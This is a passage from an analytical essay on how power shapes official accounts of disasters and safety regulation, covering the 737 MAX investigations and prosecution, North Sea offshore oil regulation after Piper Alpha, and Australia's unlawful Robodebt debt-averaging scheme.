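A finding deserves extra weight when it goes against the interest of the body that made it, and several findings on the 737 MAX did. Indonesia's committee criticised an Indonesian airline and its pilots. The FAA (2022) listed the single sensor, the repeated commands and the extent of MCAS's control over the stabiliser as safety issues in an aircraft it had certified itself. In September 2019 the NTSB, a US agency, faulted the assumptions about pilots that Boeing had made and the FAA had accepted. France's BEA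 drew attention to the crew, although blaming Boeing alone would presumably have suited Airbus better.

The Ethiopian report has no comparable finding against the airline. This alone does not make it wrong, since an honest investigation can reach a convenient conclusion. In AviationPros' *Final Report on Boeing 737 Max Crash Sparks Dispute Over Pilot Error*, Jeff Guzzetti, a former FAA and NTSB investigator, accepted that Boeing was responsible for the crashes but thought Ethiopia was trying to hide failings by the crew and the airline. Javier de Luis, an aerospace professor whose sister died on the flight, was distressed at the harm that such challenges to the report could do. Ethiopia's motives are harder to judge than how the investigators handled evidence against their conclusion.

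The Ethiopian investigators can be faulted for how they handled the broken sensor. They thought it had probably failed because of production defects, while the NTSB and BEA thought a bird had hit it. According to the BEA, wind-tunnel tests and modelling had ruled out everything except an impact, and the Ethiopians had seen the results in September 2019. The NTSB says the final report left this evidence out. The sensor's manufacturer had carried out the analysis and had an interest in the result, so the Ethiopian bureau had good reason to question the tests but not to omit them. The dispute matters less to the case against MCAS, because if a bird can break a sensor, that is another reason not to depend on only one.

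The treatment of speed raises a similar doubt. The Ethiopian analysis first says that the trim wheel took great force to turn because of the stabiliser's position and the high speed. It later attributes the force to the captain's pull on the column "rather than the airspeed". Simulator tests gave this some support, since the wheel was extremely hard to turn at 220 knots as well as at 340. But the second explanation leaves out the effect of the crew not reducing thrust, which was one of their clearest departures from normal practice.

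The Americans also chose what to emphasize. The NTSB called it misleading to say that pilots lacked documentation on MCAS, because Boeing had given it to all MAX operators four months before the Ethiopian crash. This is correct for the months after the Lion Air crash, but it does not answer the complaint that Boeing had sold the aircraft for more than a year without telling pilots that the software existed.

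Gephart's account fits this case better than Perrow's, with one amendment. Boeing had more money and technical knowledge than anyone else involved, yet every official report on the crashes faulted its design. It faced two foreign governments, a congressional committee with access to its emails, whistleblowers and the families of the 346 people killed. The amendment concerns the crew's role, where formal authority mattered more than resources. Under the Chicago Convention, the country where an aircraft crashes normally runs the investigation, so Ethiopia wrote the official report and the NTSB and BEA could only comment on it. Sagan's premise that powerful groups have the most say over official causes holds here, though Ethiopia's power came from a treaty rather than from resources.

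### The criminal case

US prosecutors produced another official account. In January 2021 the Justice Department charged Boeing with conspiracy to defraud the United States, but agreed to defer prosecution in return for about $2.5 billion, most of it compensation for airlines. The case concerned two of Boeing's technical pilots, who had misled the FAA group responsible for training requirements about when MCAS could operate. The agreement stated that the misconduct was not widespread and that senior management had not facilitated it. Four months earlier, the House committee had described failures by Boeing's management, but the two accounts do not necessarily conflict, because the committee's criticism was of how managers ran the programme and the agreement concerned fraud.

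Perrow wrote about operators, but the settlement had a similar effect further up the company, since it confined the crime to two employees well below the executives. Prosecutors tried only one of them, Mark Forkner, and a jury acquitted him in March 2022. The Uber case, which also involved the failure of an automated system, later had a single defendant as well.

Later that year Reed O'Connor, the federal judge in Texas handling the Boeing case, had to decide whether the dead passengers counted as victims of the crime. Boeing and the Justice Department had treated the fraud as a wrong against the FAA. O'Connor ruled that the passengers would not have died without the fraud, reasoning that truthful information would have led to better training for pilots around the world, and so to different outcomes on both flights. This was a finding about cause, though nobody in the case had asked accident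 investigators for one. It is debatable because the crew of the Ethiopian flight did know about the procedure.

The deferral was about to expire in January 2024 when a panel blew out of an Alaska Airlines MAX in flight. The Justice Department then decided that Boeing had breached the agreement, and the company agreed to plead guilty. O'Connor rejected that deal in December 2024, partly over how the government would choose an independent monitor. In May 2025 the department agreed not to prosecute, in exchange for more than $1.1 billion in fines, compensation for families and spending on safety. Some families objected that this spared Boeing a trial. O'Connor dismissed the charge in November 2025, writing that he did not think the agreement served the public interest but that he had no authority to refuse. Lawyers for some of the families said they would appeal. At the time of the dismissal,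 neither Boeing nor any individual had been convicted of a crime over the two crashes.

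## North Sea oil: operators, contractors and regulators

The FAA could have refused to certify the 737 MAX, but it depended on Boeing for much of what it knew about the aircraft. Offshore oil regulators are in a similar position because oil companies run the platforms and employ many of the people who understand them. Much of the evidence about power in the shuttle and airliner cases came from inquiries into disasters, but in the North Sea, researchers have also interviewed workers, ships' officers, managers and inspectors about ordinary days.

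### Fast production and Piper Alpha

W. G. Carson, a pioneer of research on offshore safety, argued in *The Other Price of Britain's Oil* (1982) that Britain's haste to extract its oil had weakened the enforcement of safety law. He called this the "political economy of speed". Opponents of stricter enforcement claimed that it would damage the economy, and that only people directly involved with the technology should supervise the work. Carson pointed out that people had made both arguments about factories when Britain industrialised. He also found that the official figures for offshore accidents were incomplete and hard to compare with those for onshore industries. Gaps in the figures can keep a question off the agenda even if nobody intends it, because it is difficult to demand action on a death rate that nobody has calculated.

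Whyte (1999), in *Power, Ideology and the Regulation of Safety*, traced the haste to the shared interests of the oil companies, the government and the finance sector, which all stood to gain from fast extraction. He thought these interests explained why Britain gave offshore work a separate safety regime, taxed the industry lightly and was reluctant to limit production. The deaths could instead be explained by the danger of using new technology in the North Sea. Norway's record gives this some support, since 123 people died in 1980 when the Alexander Kielland, a floating hostel for oil workers, capsized in the Norwegian sector. But that danger doesn't explain why enforcement was weak, which was Carson's question.

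On 6 July 1988, gas condensate (a light liquid fuel) leaked from a pump and exploded on Piper Alpha, a platform off Scotland. According to Human Factors 101's *Piper Alpha*, 165 of the 226 people on board died, along with two rescuers. The firefighting pumps were on manual start to protect divers. The Loss Prevention Bulletin gives this as an example of putting personal safety ahead of the safety of the whole plant.

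Pipelines linked Piper Alpha to other platforms, and one of these, Tartan, kept its oil and gas flowing while Piper visibly burned. The Conversation's *The oil industry has yet to learn lessons of Piper Alpha* blames an industry belief that stopping production would cost a fortune and end the career of whoever ordered it. BTW Media stresses instead that managers on each platform controlled only their own production, so they needed clear, rehearsed rules for a disaster on a neighbouring platform. These explanations are compatible, because with such rules Tartan's managers would have known what to do, and anyone who shut down would not have had to justify the loss.

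Until then the Department of Energy, which wanted the oil produced, had also inspected the platforms. Lord Cullen's public inquiry found that these inspections had missed obvious weaknesses, according to BTW Media. The government removed this conflict of interest by moving offshore safety to the Health and Safety Executive, the national workplace regulator. Operators now had to submit a safety case, a document showing that they had identified a platform's major hazards and could control them. But Tony Barrell, the first director of the new Offshore Safety Division, still had to compete with oil companies and their contractors for good safety specialists, according to Energy Voice.

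Whyte interviewed offshore workers, managers and front-line inspectors to find out how well the new regime worked. The industry had started a cost-cutting programme in 1993, and he concluded that the Health and Safety Executive had let the regime gradually deteriorate and could not protect workers from risk. He was open about his Marxist standpoint and drew heavily on the files of an offshore union. Whyte says that fear of victimisation for raising safety problems had long kept workers from taking a full part in safety. Interviews are good evidence of whether workers had this fear, but weaker evidence that the platforms had become more dangerous.

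### Supply vessels and the platforms that hire them

Power also matters between companies that work together offshore. A supply vessel spends several days at a time delivering equipment to platforms. Its crew radios each platform an hour before arriving, and again for permission to come within 500 metres. The platform's crane then lifts off the containers while hoses transfer liquids. The two crews work for different organisations, so neither formally outranks the other, but the oil company decides whether to charter the vessel again.

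Sætrevik and colleagues (2018), in *Power imbalance between supply vessels and offshore installations may impede the communication of safety issues*, interviewed 22 captains, first officers and navigators from nine vessels working off Norway. The interviews also covered supply bases and traffic controllers, but the officers said most about the platforms. They regarded their vessels as subordinate to the platforms, and said this affected how much the two sides trusted each other, how sincerely they communicated, whether the platform explained its instructions and who decided when they disagreed. They also complained of platforms that did not answer the radio, told them too little or knew too little about work at sea. Sætrevik and colleagues warn that each side may misunderstand the other's situation, which makes accidents more likely and harder to handle.

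The study treats the officers' sense of being subordinate as evidence of power, and looks for the sources of that power in what each side controls. Platform staff may have a say in whether a vessel's charter is renewed. They can keep the vessel waiting in rough weather, or claim that drilling will stop without a certain delivery, which the vessel's officers cannot easily check. The captain has some power too, because he can disrupt the platform's work by aborting a delivery on safety grounds.

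Some of the complaints could have other causes. A platform's crew may miss a call because they are busy, and people who know each other only by radio can't see facial expressions, so they can easily misjudge each other. In *Management of collision risk* (2003), the Health and Safety Executive partly blamed incorrect radio procedure for failures to reach ships on a collision course. Its notice *Risk of collision with offshore installations from attendant vessels* cites loss of situational awareness and poor communication among officers on a ship's own bridge. But both notices concern collisions, and neither explains why an officer would be less than frank with a platform that did answer.

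Contract terms are what Dahl called the base of power, so they don't compete with power as an explanation. The Press and Journal's *Supply boat crisis threatens North Sea safety* quotes a warning from the shipping side that charter rates had fallen low enough to threaten maintenance and crewing. An owner in that position has a strong reason not to annoy a customer. Researchers could test whether the contract affects how frankly crews speak by comparing crews early in a long charter with crews whose charter is about to end. If it does, the second group should be less frank with the same platform over the same radio, whereas distance and workload would affect both groups alike. Interviewing the platforms' crews, whom this study left out, would also help. An oil company commissioned the research, so some officers may also have been careful about what they told the interviewers.

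### Two regulators with the same powers

Oil companies have more power than supply vessel operators, but they too answer to a regulator. *Permitted to be powerful?* (2018) compares Norway's Petroleum Safety Authority, now called Havtil, with the Norwegian Maritime Authority. The two agencies have equal formal authority over safety, and both mainly set goals and leave companies to work out how to meet them. Yet the petroleum regulator can get oil companies to develop high standards, while shipping companies can get by with meeting minimum standards.

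The comparison, which uses regulations and the agencies' own statements, attributes the difference to their circumstances. The Maritime Authority deals with many low-income companies that can move their business around the world, and it wants them to choose Norway. Its overall objective, according to *The NMA's functions*, is to be "the preferred maritime administration". A shipowner who finds its inspectors too strict can register the ship elsewhere, whereas an oil company cannot move its field and will probably want more fields. Bye, Rosness and Røyrvik (2015), in *‘Culture’ as a tool and stumbling block for learning*, note that the petroleum authorities have considerable informal power because they influence who gets future exploration licences. *Taming a globalized industry* also finds that internationalisation weakens national regulators of shipping, though it suggests that digital data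 and cooperation between countries could restore some of their influence.

The oil companies' wealth complicates the comparison, because they can afford high standards and stand to lose a great deal in a disaster, so they might maintain those standards even with a weaker regulator. Dahl's measure would leave out whatever the companies would have done anyway, but *Permitted to be powerful?* does not estimate how much that is. It partly accepts the point about wealth, since it concludes that self-regulation works only when both companies and regulators have enough resources.

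Still, the result matters for risk governance, the arrangements through which a society decides which risks to accept and how to control them. Legal powers alone are a poor guide to a regulator's strength, so a government should also ask whether companies can leave, what else the regulator has to achieve, how many specialists it employs and whether ministers will support it in a dispute. A more direct test is how often companies make expensive changes they had resisted.

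### Regulation by dialogue

Until 1985 Norway regulated offshore safety mainly through checklists and government approvals. After the Kielland disaster and an earlier blowout, it made companies responsible for monitoring their own compliance. The Petroleum Safety Authority now prefers to resolve most problems by talking to the companies. Forseth and Rosness (2018), in *Dialogue in asymmetrical power relations*, studied how this works through 37 focus groups and interviews with 105 people. A government-appointed expert committee had conducted most of these in 2013. Their analysis covers the ministry, the regulator and the major oil companies.

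The regulator's staff described these talks as a ritual in which both sides have roles and nobody reveals everything. If talking fails, the regulator can issue orders, impose fines or halt work, a range one official called "from smile to pistol". In 2017 it stopped production on Goliat, the largest platform in the Norwegian part of the Barents Sea, because electrical faults could have caused a major accident, according to *The Power of Dialogue* (Forseth, 2024). In 2021 it issued formal orders to the oil company Equinor over safety problems at two installations, according to the trade magazine Offshore.

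Forseth and Rosness argue that the regulator's main source of power is the identity it offers companies. It treats them as serious, responsible firms that can regulate themselves, and it publishes its inspection and accident reports, so a company that fails to improve risks losing that reputation. Forseth and Rosness think this works better than fines. It is close to the kind of power Lukes described, since the regulator would be shaping what companies want to be.

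The interviews support this only in part. One manager said his company had sometimes carried out investigations that the regulator had requested but not ordered, just to get some peace. The regulator clearly influenced the company, but the motive sounds more like weariness than pride. Companies may also cooperate because they know about the orders and fines, or because they are thinking about their next licence. To separate these motives, researchers would need cases in which a company's reputation was at stake but its licences and money were not.

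The companies could resist the regulator by delaying, withholding information or refusing to hand over internal documents, and one declined to let the regulator approach its board. Shop stewards said that their company had responded to sanctions by sending lawyers to the ministry, which bypassed the regulator. The regulator always announces its visits in advance, and a safety representative compared a visit to having ten mothers-in-law come to stay, because everyone cleaned every corner first.

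The regulator therefore has much the same problem as a platform whose supply vessels are not fully frank with it. The stronger party gets worse information because the weaker one has reason to fear its reaction. Some managers wanted conversations that could not lead to enforcement later. This would probably make them more candid, but if they revealed a serious danger, the regulator would have to ignore it or break its promise.

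### "Poor HSE culture"

The regulator's influence over companies also has limits, as it found when it tried to change their culture. In 2001 Norway began requiring oil companies to promote a sound health, safety and environment (HSE) culture. The regulator did not define "HSE culture", and some of its staff said this was deliberate, to make companies think about it for themselves. Bye and colleagues interviewed six of the regulator's staff and analysed the documents they mentioned, including five accident reports.

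One report concerned a worker who was fatally crushed between two containers during a lifting operation in November 2002. The investigators found that people had often broken procedures together, and took this as a sign of poor HSE culture. They then listed HSE culture among the causes of the broken procedures, which made the explanation circular. They also concluded that the company had violated the rule requiring a sound culture. Bye and colleagues saw a tendency in such reports to accept culture as a root cause and look no deeper. An investigator who stops there does not have to ask whether the crew had time to follow the procedure, or who decided how many people to send. The report on the 2002 death did also name poor training and supervision, and it criticised the company for knowing about the violations and doing nothing.

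When the regulator first used such language in accident reports, newspapers seized on it and one company's share price fell, according to the regulator's staff. The unions felt the regulator had insulted their members. Many companies responded with programmes to correct the attitudes and behaviour of individual employees. This dismayed the regulator, which had been concerned about management and the working environment. It had the power to make companies act on the word "culture" but could not control how they interpreted it.

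Power may explain why the companies chose the interpretation that demanded least of senior managers, much as Silbey's criticism of safety culture would predict. Bye and colleagues put more emphasis on the vagueness of the term and on investigators whose job was to find violations. The reports had linked poor culture to broken rules, so a manager could sincerely have concluded that the remedy was to make people follow the rules. Both explanations are plausible, and the documents don't show what the managers had in mind. In 2011 the regulator rewrote the requirement, and its guidelines now state that culture is not a quality of individuals.

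Bye and colleagues suggest leaving "HSE culture" out of accident investigations. They also recommend separating investigations meant for punishment from those meant for learning. Norway already does this in transport, where the police handle violations and an independent board looks for lessons.

### The case for three-party cooperation

The case for dialogue depends on checks by the regulator and the unions rather than on trust in oil companies. The Norwegian government's *The HSE regime in the Norwegian petroleum industry* argues that companies can find better solutions if they make the detailed choices themselves, with the authorities' supervision added to their own checks. The unions also watch both the company and the regulator. Workers' representatives attend the regulator's meetings with companies, so a manager who gives a flattering account does so in front of people who know the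 platform. Safety representatives can halt work that puts anyone in immediate danger without risking a financial loss. At national level, employers, unions and the state meet in two standing forums.

Britain's approach to self-regulation began with the Robens report of 1972, which led to the country's main workplace safety law. The report blamed accidents largely on apathy and saw no legitimate scope for bargaining over safety. Whyte describes how Nichols and Armstrong tested the apathy explanation in a factory with progressive managers and the motto "Safety before Production". In all five accidents they examined, the workers had been trying to keep production going or restart it. Norway's model allows for conflicting as well as shared interests between employers and workers, which fits those accidents much better than apathy does.

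The model also survived an open conflict around 2000, when unions claimed that cost-cutting had made the Norwegian sector more dangerous and companies claimed it had never been safer. The government stepped in, and the parties set up new forums and supported a research project to measure the level of risk. Forseth and Rosness call this alternation of conflict and cooperation "boxing and dancing". In a later dispute, the regulator invited the other parties to discuss a controversial well design, which they unanimously rejected. Forseth describes this as agenda power, although here the regulator used it to bring an issue into open discussion.

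Havtil's *Balancing trust and authority* cites reviews in 2013 and 2017 that favoured keeping the system. This support is useful but not entirely independent, because the group behind the 2017 review came from the companies, the unions and the government. Norway's tradition of trust and cooperation at work cannot explain the results alone. Wasilkiewicz Edwin, Nilsen and Albrechtsen (2021) report that fatal accidents are more frequent in Norwegian construction than in petroleum, although both industries share that tradition.

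Cooperation can become too comfortable. One manager told the researchers that people tried too hard to reach consensus, and that disagreement was a sign the forums were working. After unions again raised concerns about accidents and cost-cutting, the Office of the Auditor General of Norway investigated the regulator's work (2018–2019), with Goliat as one of its cases. According to Forseth, it found the regulator too reluctant to use strong sanctions but did not recommend giving up dialogue. That seems the right balance, because companies have more reason to take dialogue seriously if they expect an order when it fails. *Changes in Framework Conditions in the Norwegian Petroleum Industry* (2022), a review of 119 articles, found that companies' cost cuts had helped make their organisations more complex and had put three-party cooperation under pressure.

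In May 2023 the Norwegian government moved responsibility for the regulator from the labour minister to the oil and energy minister. It argued, in a press release reproduced on the blog Bud's Offshore Energy, that one minister should be responsible for the whole sector. Britain had done the opposite in response to Piper Alpha, taking offshore safety away from its energy department. Norway's regulator is still a separate agency, but it now answers to a minister who also wants the oil produced. The outcome of the next dispute over a costly shutdown will be better evidence of the regulator's influence than its legal mandate is.

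## Robodebt: an automated debt system and the people it accused

The Australians targeted by the Robodebt scheme had far less protection than workers on Norwegian oil platforms, who have unions, safety representatives and a place at the regulator's meetings with their employers. From 2015 to 2019, the Australian government matched tax and welfare records by computer and used the results to demand money from hundreds of thousands of current and former welfare recipients, many of whom owed nothing. The method was unlawful, and government lawyers had warned before the scheme began that it might be.

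The fullest account comes from the Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme (2023), a public inquiry led by Catherine Holmes, a former chief justice of Queensland. She heard 115 witnesses and obtained more than 950,000 government documents.

### How averaging created debts

Australian income support depends on what a person earns each fortnight. Recipients declared their earnings to Centrelink, the payments service run by the Department of Human Services. Employers reported wages to the tax office, but did not have to specify when in the financial year the person had earned them. Holmes's overview in Tasmanian Times' *Report* (2023) describes how a computer compared the two sets of records and the department told recipients to go online and explain any discrepancy. If a recipient did not reply, or accepted the employer's figure, the system divided that figure evenly over the period the employer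 had reported and treated the result as the person's income in each fortnight of that period.

Suppose someone earns A$2,000 a fortnight for the first half of the year, then loses the job and lives on benefits for the second half, correctly declaring no income. The employer reports A$26,000 for the year. The system spreads this evenly over 26 fortnights, which assigns A$1,000 to each of the 13 fortnights on benefits. It therefore calculates A$13,000 of undeclared income for a period in which the person earned nothing.

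The debt would be smaller than A$13,000, because benefits fall gradually as income rises. If the benefit fell by 50 cents for every dollar of income above A$200 a fortnight (a simplified, invented rule), the system would calculate an overpayment of A$400 a fortnight, or A$5,200 in all. It could then add a 10 per cent penalty.

Averaging is accurate for someone who earns the same amount all year, or whose employer reports exact dates for a steady job. Peter Whiteford, a social policy researcher who wrote a report for the inquiry, pointed out in Austaxpolicy that it fails for people without standard full-time hours, particularly students, because the academic year does not match the tax year. These people are also likely to need benefits for part of a year.

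Human Services had used averaging before, but rarely, and usually when the recipient agreed that it reflected their earnings. It had also matched tax data for years. Staff picked out about 20,000 of the most suspicious files a year, contacted the recipients and, if necessary, asked employers for details. Robodebt was meant to cover 866,857 discrepancies from three financial years with as little staff involvement as possible. The government expected the package of measures that included it to save A$1.7 billion over five years. From September 2016 the department sent 20,000 notices a week, about as many as the files it had previously reviewed in a year.

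### Ministers, officials and the missing law

A separate Department of Social Services was responsible for welfare policy and law. In late 2014 its lawyers advised that averaging might not be consistent with the legislation. According to the Attorney-General's Department's *Summary of the Robodebt Royal Commission report* (2023), an internal Human Services analysis in 2014 found that just over 95 per cent of debts calculated by averaging differed from the manually calculated amount. Some of the differences may have been small, but the result was a good reason to stop and check the method.

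The officials who first proposed the scheme seem to have honestly misread a section of the law that allows averaging only in specific circumstances. Holmes found no evidence that they knew then that their plan was unlawful. What happened next is much harder to explain as a mistake.

In February 2015 Scott Morrison, then minister for social services and later prime minister, signed a brief stating that the plan would need a change in the law. He agreed that officials should develop the plan and work on the legislation. The law would have had to change retrospectively the terms on which people had received their benefits, and Holmes thought it would certainly have met opposition in Parliament. The proposal that went to a Cabinet committee the following month stated that no legislation was necessary. It did not mention averaging and falsely claimed that the department would assess income as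 before. A few edits to a document were enough to exercise agenda power. Cabinet approved the scheme without considering whether averaging was legal, and Parliament never got to vote on it.

It is harder to say whose power this was. An investigator who followed Dahl's advice and established who proposed what would attribute it to middle-ranking officials in the compliance branch of Human Services. But these officials were under pressure to find savings, and Morrison had publicly promised to be a "strong welfare cop on the beat". Holmes concluded that the proposal responded precisely to the agenda Morrison had communicated. A minister has considerable influence when his staff propose what they expect him to want, even if he never gives an order.

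Holmes found that Mark Withnell, a general manager at Human Services, had set out to mislead Cabinet. She also found that Kathryn Campbell, the head of the department, knew the proposal was misleading but chose to stay silent, and that Morrison allowed Cabinet to be misled because he did not ask why the need for legislation had disappeared within weeks.

Junior staff objected without success. Colleen Taylor, a compliance officer, was worried that the new process could not gather the information needed to calculate a debt properly. In early 2016 she raised this with her supervisor and a help desk, then with her directors, and in January 2017 she emailed Campbell herself. According to the Attorney-General's Department, Holmes found that Campbell failed to engage with Taylor's concerns. It is hard to see what more Taylor should have said, as it is with the Challenger engineers.

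Other bad news did not reach Campbell, at least in writing. In a 2015 pilot, about 60 per cent of recipients did not respond to the department's attempts to contact them, far more than the budget had assumed. Officials drafted a brief to Campbell on the results, but it did not go to her. Holmes thought Campbell might have preferred to hear the results orally, or her staff might have been afraid to deliver them. Either way, no one had a written warning to act on, much as Sagan's theory would predict.

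In January 2017 an acting head of Human Services asked for legal advice on averaging. Holmes found that Campbell told officials to stop working on the reply because she worried it might expose the scheme's unlawfulness to an investigator. In August 2018 the law firm Clayton Utz sent Social Services a draft advice that averaging was not permissible. The department did not have the draft finalised or act on it, and Lawyers Weekly reports that it did not urgently share the advice with Human Services, which was still collecting the money.

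### The Ombudsman and the tribunal

Campbell was worried about the Commonwealth Ombudsman, an independent official who investigates the conduct of government departments. In early 2017 the Ombudsman's office began investigating Robodebt, including whether it was legal. Social Services sent the office a new in-house opinion that supported averaging as a last resort, but did not send the 2014 advice. When the office pressed for earlier advice, senior officials handed it over and falsely said that Human Services had since changed the process to deal with the problem.

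The Ombudsman's report, published in April 2017 after considerable input from Human Services, did not raise the question of whether the scheme was lawful. Ministers then cited the report as proof that it was. According to The Canberra Times, Holmes concluded that the investigation "did more harm than good".

The departments' power explains only part of this failure. The Ombudsman's office was independent, had seen the key 2014 advice by then and had drafted a passage on legality. It left the passage out, though Holmes found that the acting Ombudsman could have included it. Holmes recommended a legal duty on departments to help the Ombudsman, which would stop them from withholding advice but would not make an investigator willing to contradict them.

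Recipients could also appeal to the Administrative Appeals Tribunal. Some members cancelled debts because an average could not, by itself, prove what anyone had earned. Human Services disagreed, so it should have referred these decisions to Social Services, which could have appealed. It should also have stopped using averages in the meantime. Instead it followed the tribunal's orders in each individual case and kept using averages for everyone else. The tribunal did not publish decisions at this level, which made them easier to ignore. Human Services lost these disputes, but a count of wins and losses would miss its power to decide whether a loss changed how it treated other recipients.

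Two Federal Court cases changed this. In the earlier one, government lawyers advised in March 2019 that averaging had no legal basis for the applicant, whose pay was irregular. Human Services recalculated her debt as zero, hoping this would end the case, but also took steps to consult the Solicitor-General, one of the government's most senior lawyers. In September he confirmed that an average could not support a debt without further evidence of steady earnings. The government settled the other case in November 2019, about five years after the first legal warning, and the court declared that averaged income was not enough to establish a debt.

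### Disproving a debt

Under the old system, staff investigated before claiming that anyone owed money. Robodebt reversed the burden of proof, so the system would raise a debt unless the recipient produced evidence against the employer's figure.

This was often very hard. The inquiries went back up to five years, while the department's website had told people to keep payslips for only six months. Some employers had closed or would not help, and some recipients were embarrassed to tell a former employer that they had been on benefits. The department left the compliance division's telephone number off the letters to push people towards the website. Many former recipients had moved and never received a letter, so the system averaged their income by default. Others logged in and confirmed the annual total, which was correct, without any warning that the system would then spread it over the year.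 By 27 January 2017, according to the overview in the Tasmanian Times, 99,404 people had debts based on averaging, 76 per cent of those who had gone through the online system.

The debt notices did not explain the calculation, so people had to disprove debts they could not check. Thiokol's engineers were similarly expected to prove that launching Challenger was unsafe the night before the launch, but they had their own data.

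Human Services also controlled the income that many of these people lived on. It could deduct a debt from current benefits, take it from a tax refund or send in debt collectors. SBS's Russian-language report *Отчет Королевской комиссии по схеме Robodebt* describes a widow with three children who received a demand for A$3,000. She tried to reach a legal centre but gave up because of the waiting list, then borrowed money to pay. Because she paid out of fear of losing her benefits, her payment doesn't show whether she owed the money.

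The department's statistics had the same weakness. It announced that about 80 per cent of the letters sent in the second half of 2016 had ended in a debt, and critics called the other 20 per cent an error rate. Both sides treated the remaining debts as real, although many were based only on averages. Foucault described this kind of power, which works through routine and knowledge. The system used an average as evidence of earnings in place of what the recipient had declared at the time, and no official had to decide that a particular person was lying.

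In early 2017 Alan Tudge, the minister for human services, tried to discourage criticism of the scheme by using recipients' information in the media. Holmes called this an abuse of power. By July 2017 Tudge knew that at least two people had died by suicide and that their families thought the scheme had been a factor, but he did not order a comprehensive review.

Some recipients had been overpaid, and a government has good reason to recover public money. Holmes accepted this but doubted that many of the debts were large enough to justify the disruption, or even the cost of collection, and the scheme never produced the promised savings.

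### Refunds, compensation and inquiries

In May 2020 the Solicitor-General advised the government that it was bound to lose part of a class action by recipients. The government then agreed to refund A$746 million to about 381,000 people and cancel debts of A$1.751 billion. The New Daily (2023) reports that Bill Shorten, a minister in the next government, said the scheme had affected 433,000 people. The higher figure probably includes people who received a debt but had not paid anything.

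The government settled the class action in November 2020 for A$112 million. That is less than A$300 for each of the 381,000 people who received refunds, though not all of them qualified for a share. The widow whom SBS interviewed received no compensation. Holmes saw no practical way to set up a wider compensation scheme. In September 2025, after her inquiry revealed how much officials knew, the government agreed to pay a further A$475 million to settle an appeal in the class action, subject to court approval.

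The inquiries into individuals moved slowly. In 2024 the Australian Public Service Commission found that Renée Leon, who succeeded Campbell at Human Services, had breached public service law 13 times, including by misrepresenting legal advice and delaying advice to her minister. Holmes had also referred six people to the new National Anti-Corruption Commission. Monash Lens' *NACC investigation into Robodebt reveals public service corruption* identifies them as Morrison and five officials. The commission at first declined to investigate. Its inspector then found that the commissioner had committed "officer misconduct" by not fully removing himself from that decision, as The Conversation's *In failing to probe Robodebt, Australia's anti-corruption body fell* explains.

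The commission eventually began its investigation in April 2025 and published its findings in March 2026. It found that two of the six had engaged in serious corrupt conduct. Withnell had intentionally misled Social Services officers in 2015, while they were preparing the proposal for Cabinet. Serena Wilson, a deputy head of Social Services, had intentionally misled the Ombudsman in 2017. The National Anti-Corruption Commission's *Operation Myrtleford Investigation Report* (2026) particularly cites her omission of the 2014 legal advice. The commission did not refer either of them for prosecution, because key admissions they had made to it could not be used as evidence in a criminal court.

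The commission found no corrupt conduct by Morrison. Michael West Media's *'Grossly disappointing'* reports that it attributed his failure to notice the misleading advice to shortcomings in the departments. Morrison (2026), in *Statement regarding NACC rejection of Robodebt Royal Commission findings regarding Morrison conduct*, welcomed this as a rejection of Holmes's findings against him. The two inquiries differ partly because they asked different questions, since a minister can fail to ask something obvious without being corrupt. But they also imply different accounts of power. Holmes held that a minister who wants savings and has been told they need a new law must ask what happened to that law. The commission put more weight on officials' power over a minister who depends on them for information.

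Outsiders will find it hard to judge which account is better, because the National Anti-Corruption Commission (NACC) heard 39 witnesses in private, whereas Holmes streamed her hearings live. Independent Australia's *NACC's non-public 'Robodebt Six' hearings failed us all* criticised the decision to hold the hearings in private.

### What a technical audit would have found

An auditor who tested the software in late 2016 would have found many faults. It sometimes deleted income that people had declared, and it counted the same earnings twice when it failed to match an employer's name. It also mishandled certain allowances, and the website sometimes went down. Human Services had launched the software without testing its screens on users.

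Repairing all of this would have left the imaginary A$13,000 in place, because the software was designed to divide annual income by the number of fortnights. Checking a system against its own rules can miss a fault in those rules, as the Ombudsman's 2017 report shows. It listed numerous technical problems but concluded that the system raised accurate debts on the information available. System safety researchers criticise tests of single components for much the same reason. Tudge's improvements had a similar limit. From 2017, staff had to take a manual step before the system could average anyone's income, but this did not make the average more accurate.

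A better audit would have taken a sample of automated debts and recalculated them from payslips. Human Services had done something close to this in its 2014 analysis. The department therefore had the technical knowledge, but it lacked someone with the authority to stop the scheme who was willing to act on the result. An outside auditor with the right to publish would have been harder to ignore.

Holmes recommended that the government consider making departments' algorithms and business rules available to independent experts. She also suggested a body to audit automated decisions for technical quality, fairness, bias and ease of use. Her list does not include lawfulness, although other recommendations would require Cabinet proposals to include any legal advice on whether they need legislation.

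### Fairness and implied weights

Many researchers test decision systems for fairness between groups, such as whether a system wrongly accuses women as often as men. Robodebt could have passed this test if averaging had wronged both equally. The economist Maximilian Kasy and the computer scientist Rediet Abebe criticised such tests in *Fairness, Equality, and Power in Algorithmic Decision-Making* (2021). Fairness in this sense means treating people of equal "merit" alike, and merit depends on what the decision-maker is trying to achieve. *Disaggregated Interventions to Reduce Inequality* (2021) summarises their argument that an algorithm can therefore be fair by this standard and still reinforce existing inequality. Robodebt's objective was to save money. A fairness test would have checked whether the department treated people with the same discrepancy alike, but not who chose that objective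 or who decided that a discrepancy was evidence of a debt.

Kasy and Abebe suggested studying how an algorithm changes inequality, and also what distribution of power would make sense of its decisions. The idea about power can be put in a simplified form. Let Yᵢ(d) be how well off person i is under a decision rule d, and let ωᵢ be the weight that the decision-maker gives to that person's welfare. The decision-maker then chooses the rule that maximises

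W(d) = Σᵢ ωᵢ Yᵢ(d)

An economist would normally choose the weights and look for the best rule. Here the analyst starts from the rule actually in use, d\*, and looks for weights that would make it the best choice:

Σᵢ ωᵢ Yᵢ(d\*) ≥ Σᵢ ωᵢ Yᵢ(d) for every available alternative d

A person has a high weight when the rule treats their interests as important, and Kasy and Abebe interpret these weights as a measure of power.

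Suppose an agency has time to check only one of two files before it raises debts. A check would save Ann, who has a steady job, from A$200 of false debt, or Ben, who works irregular shifts, from A$800. The agency checks Ann's file. That is the best choice only if saving Ann from a dollar of false debt matters at least four times as much as saving Ben from one, so the agency is acting as if it does. Comparing men with women, or one age group with another, might never reveal this unequal weighting, because every group includes people like Ann and Ben.

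The weights depend on strong assumptions. The analyst has to know what alternatives the agency had, and the agency has to have known what its choice would do. If the agency wrongly believed that Ann had more to lose, the ratio of four reflects that mistake rather than a preference for Ann. Robodebt officials expected far larger savings than they got, so weights calculated from the actual results would misrepresent the trade-offs they were willing to make.

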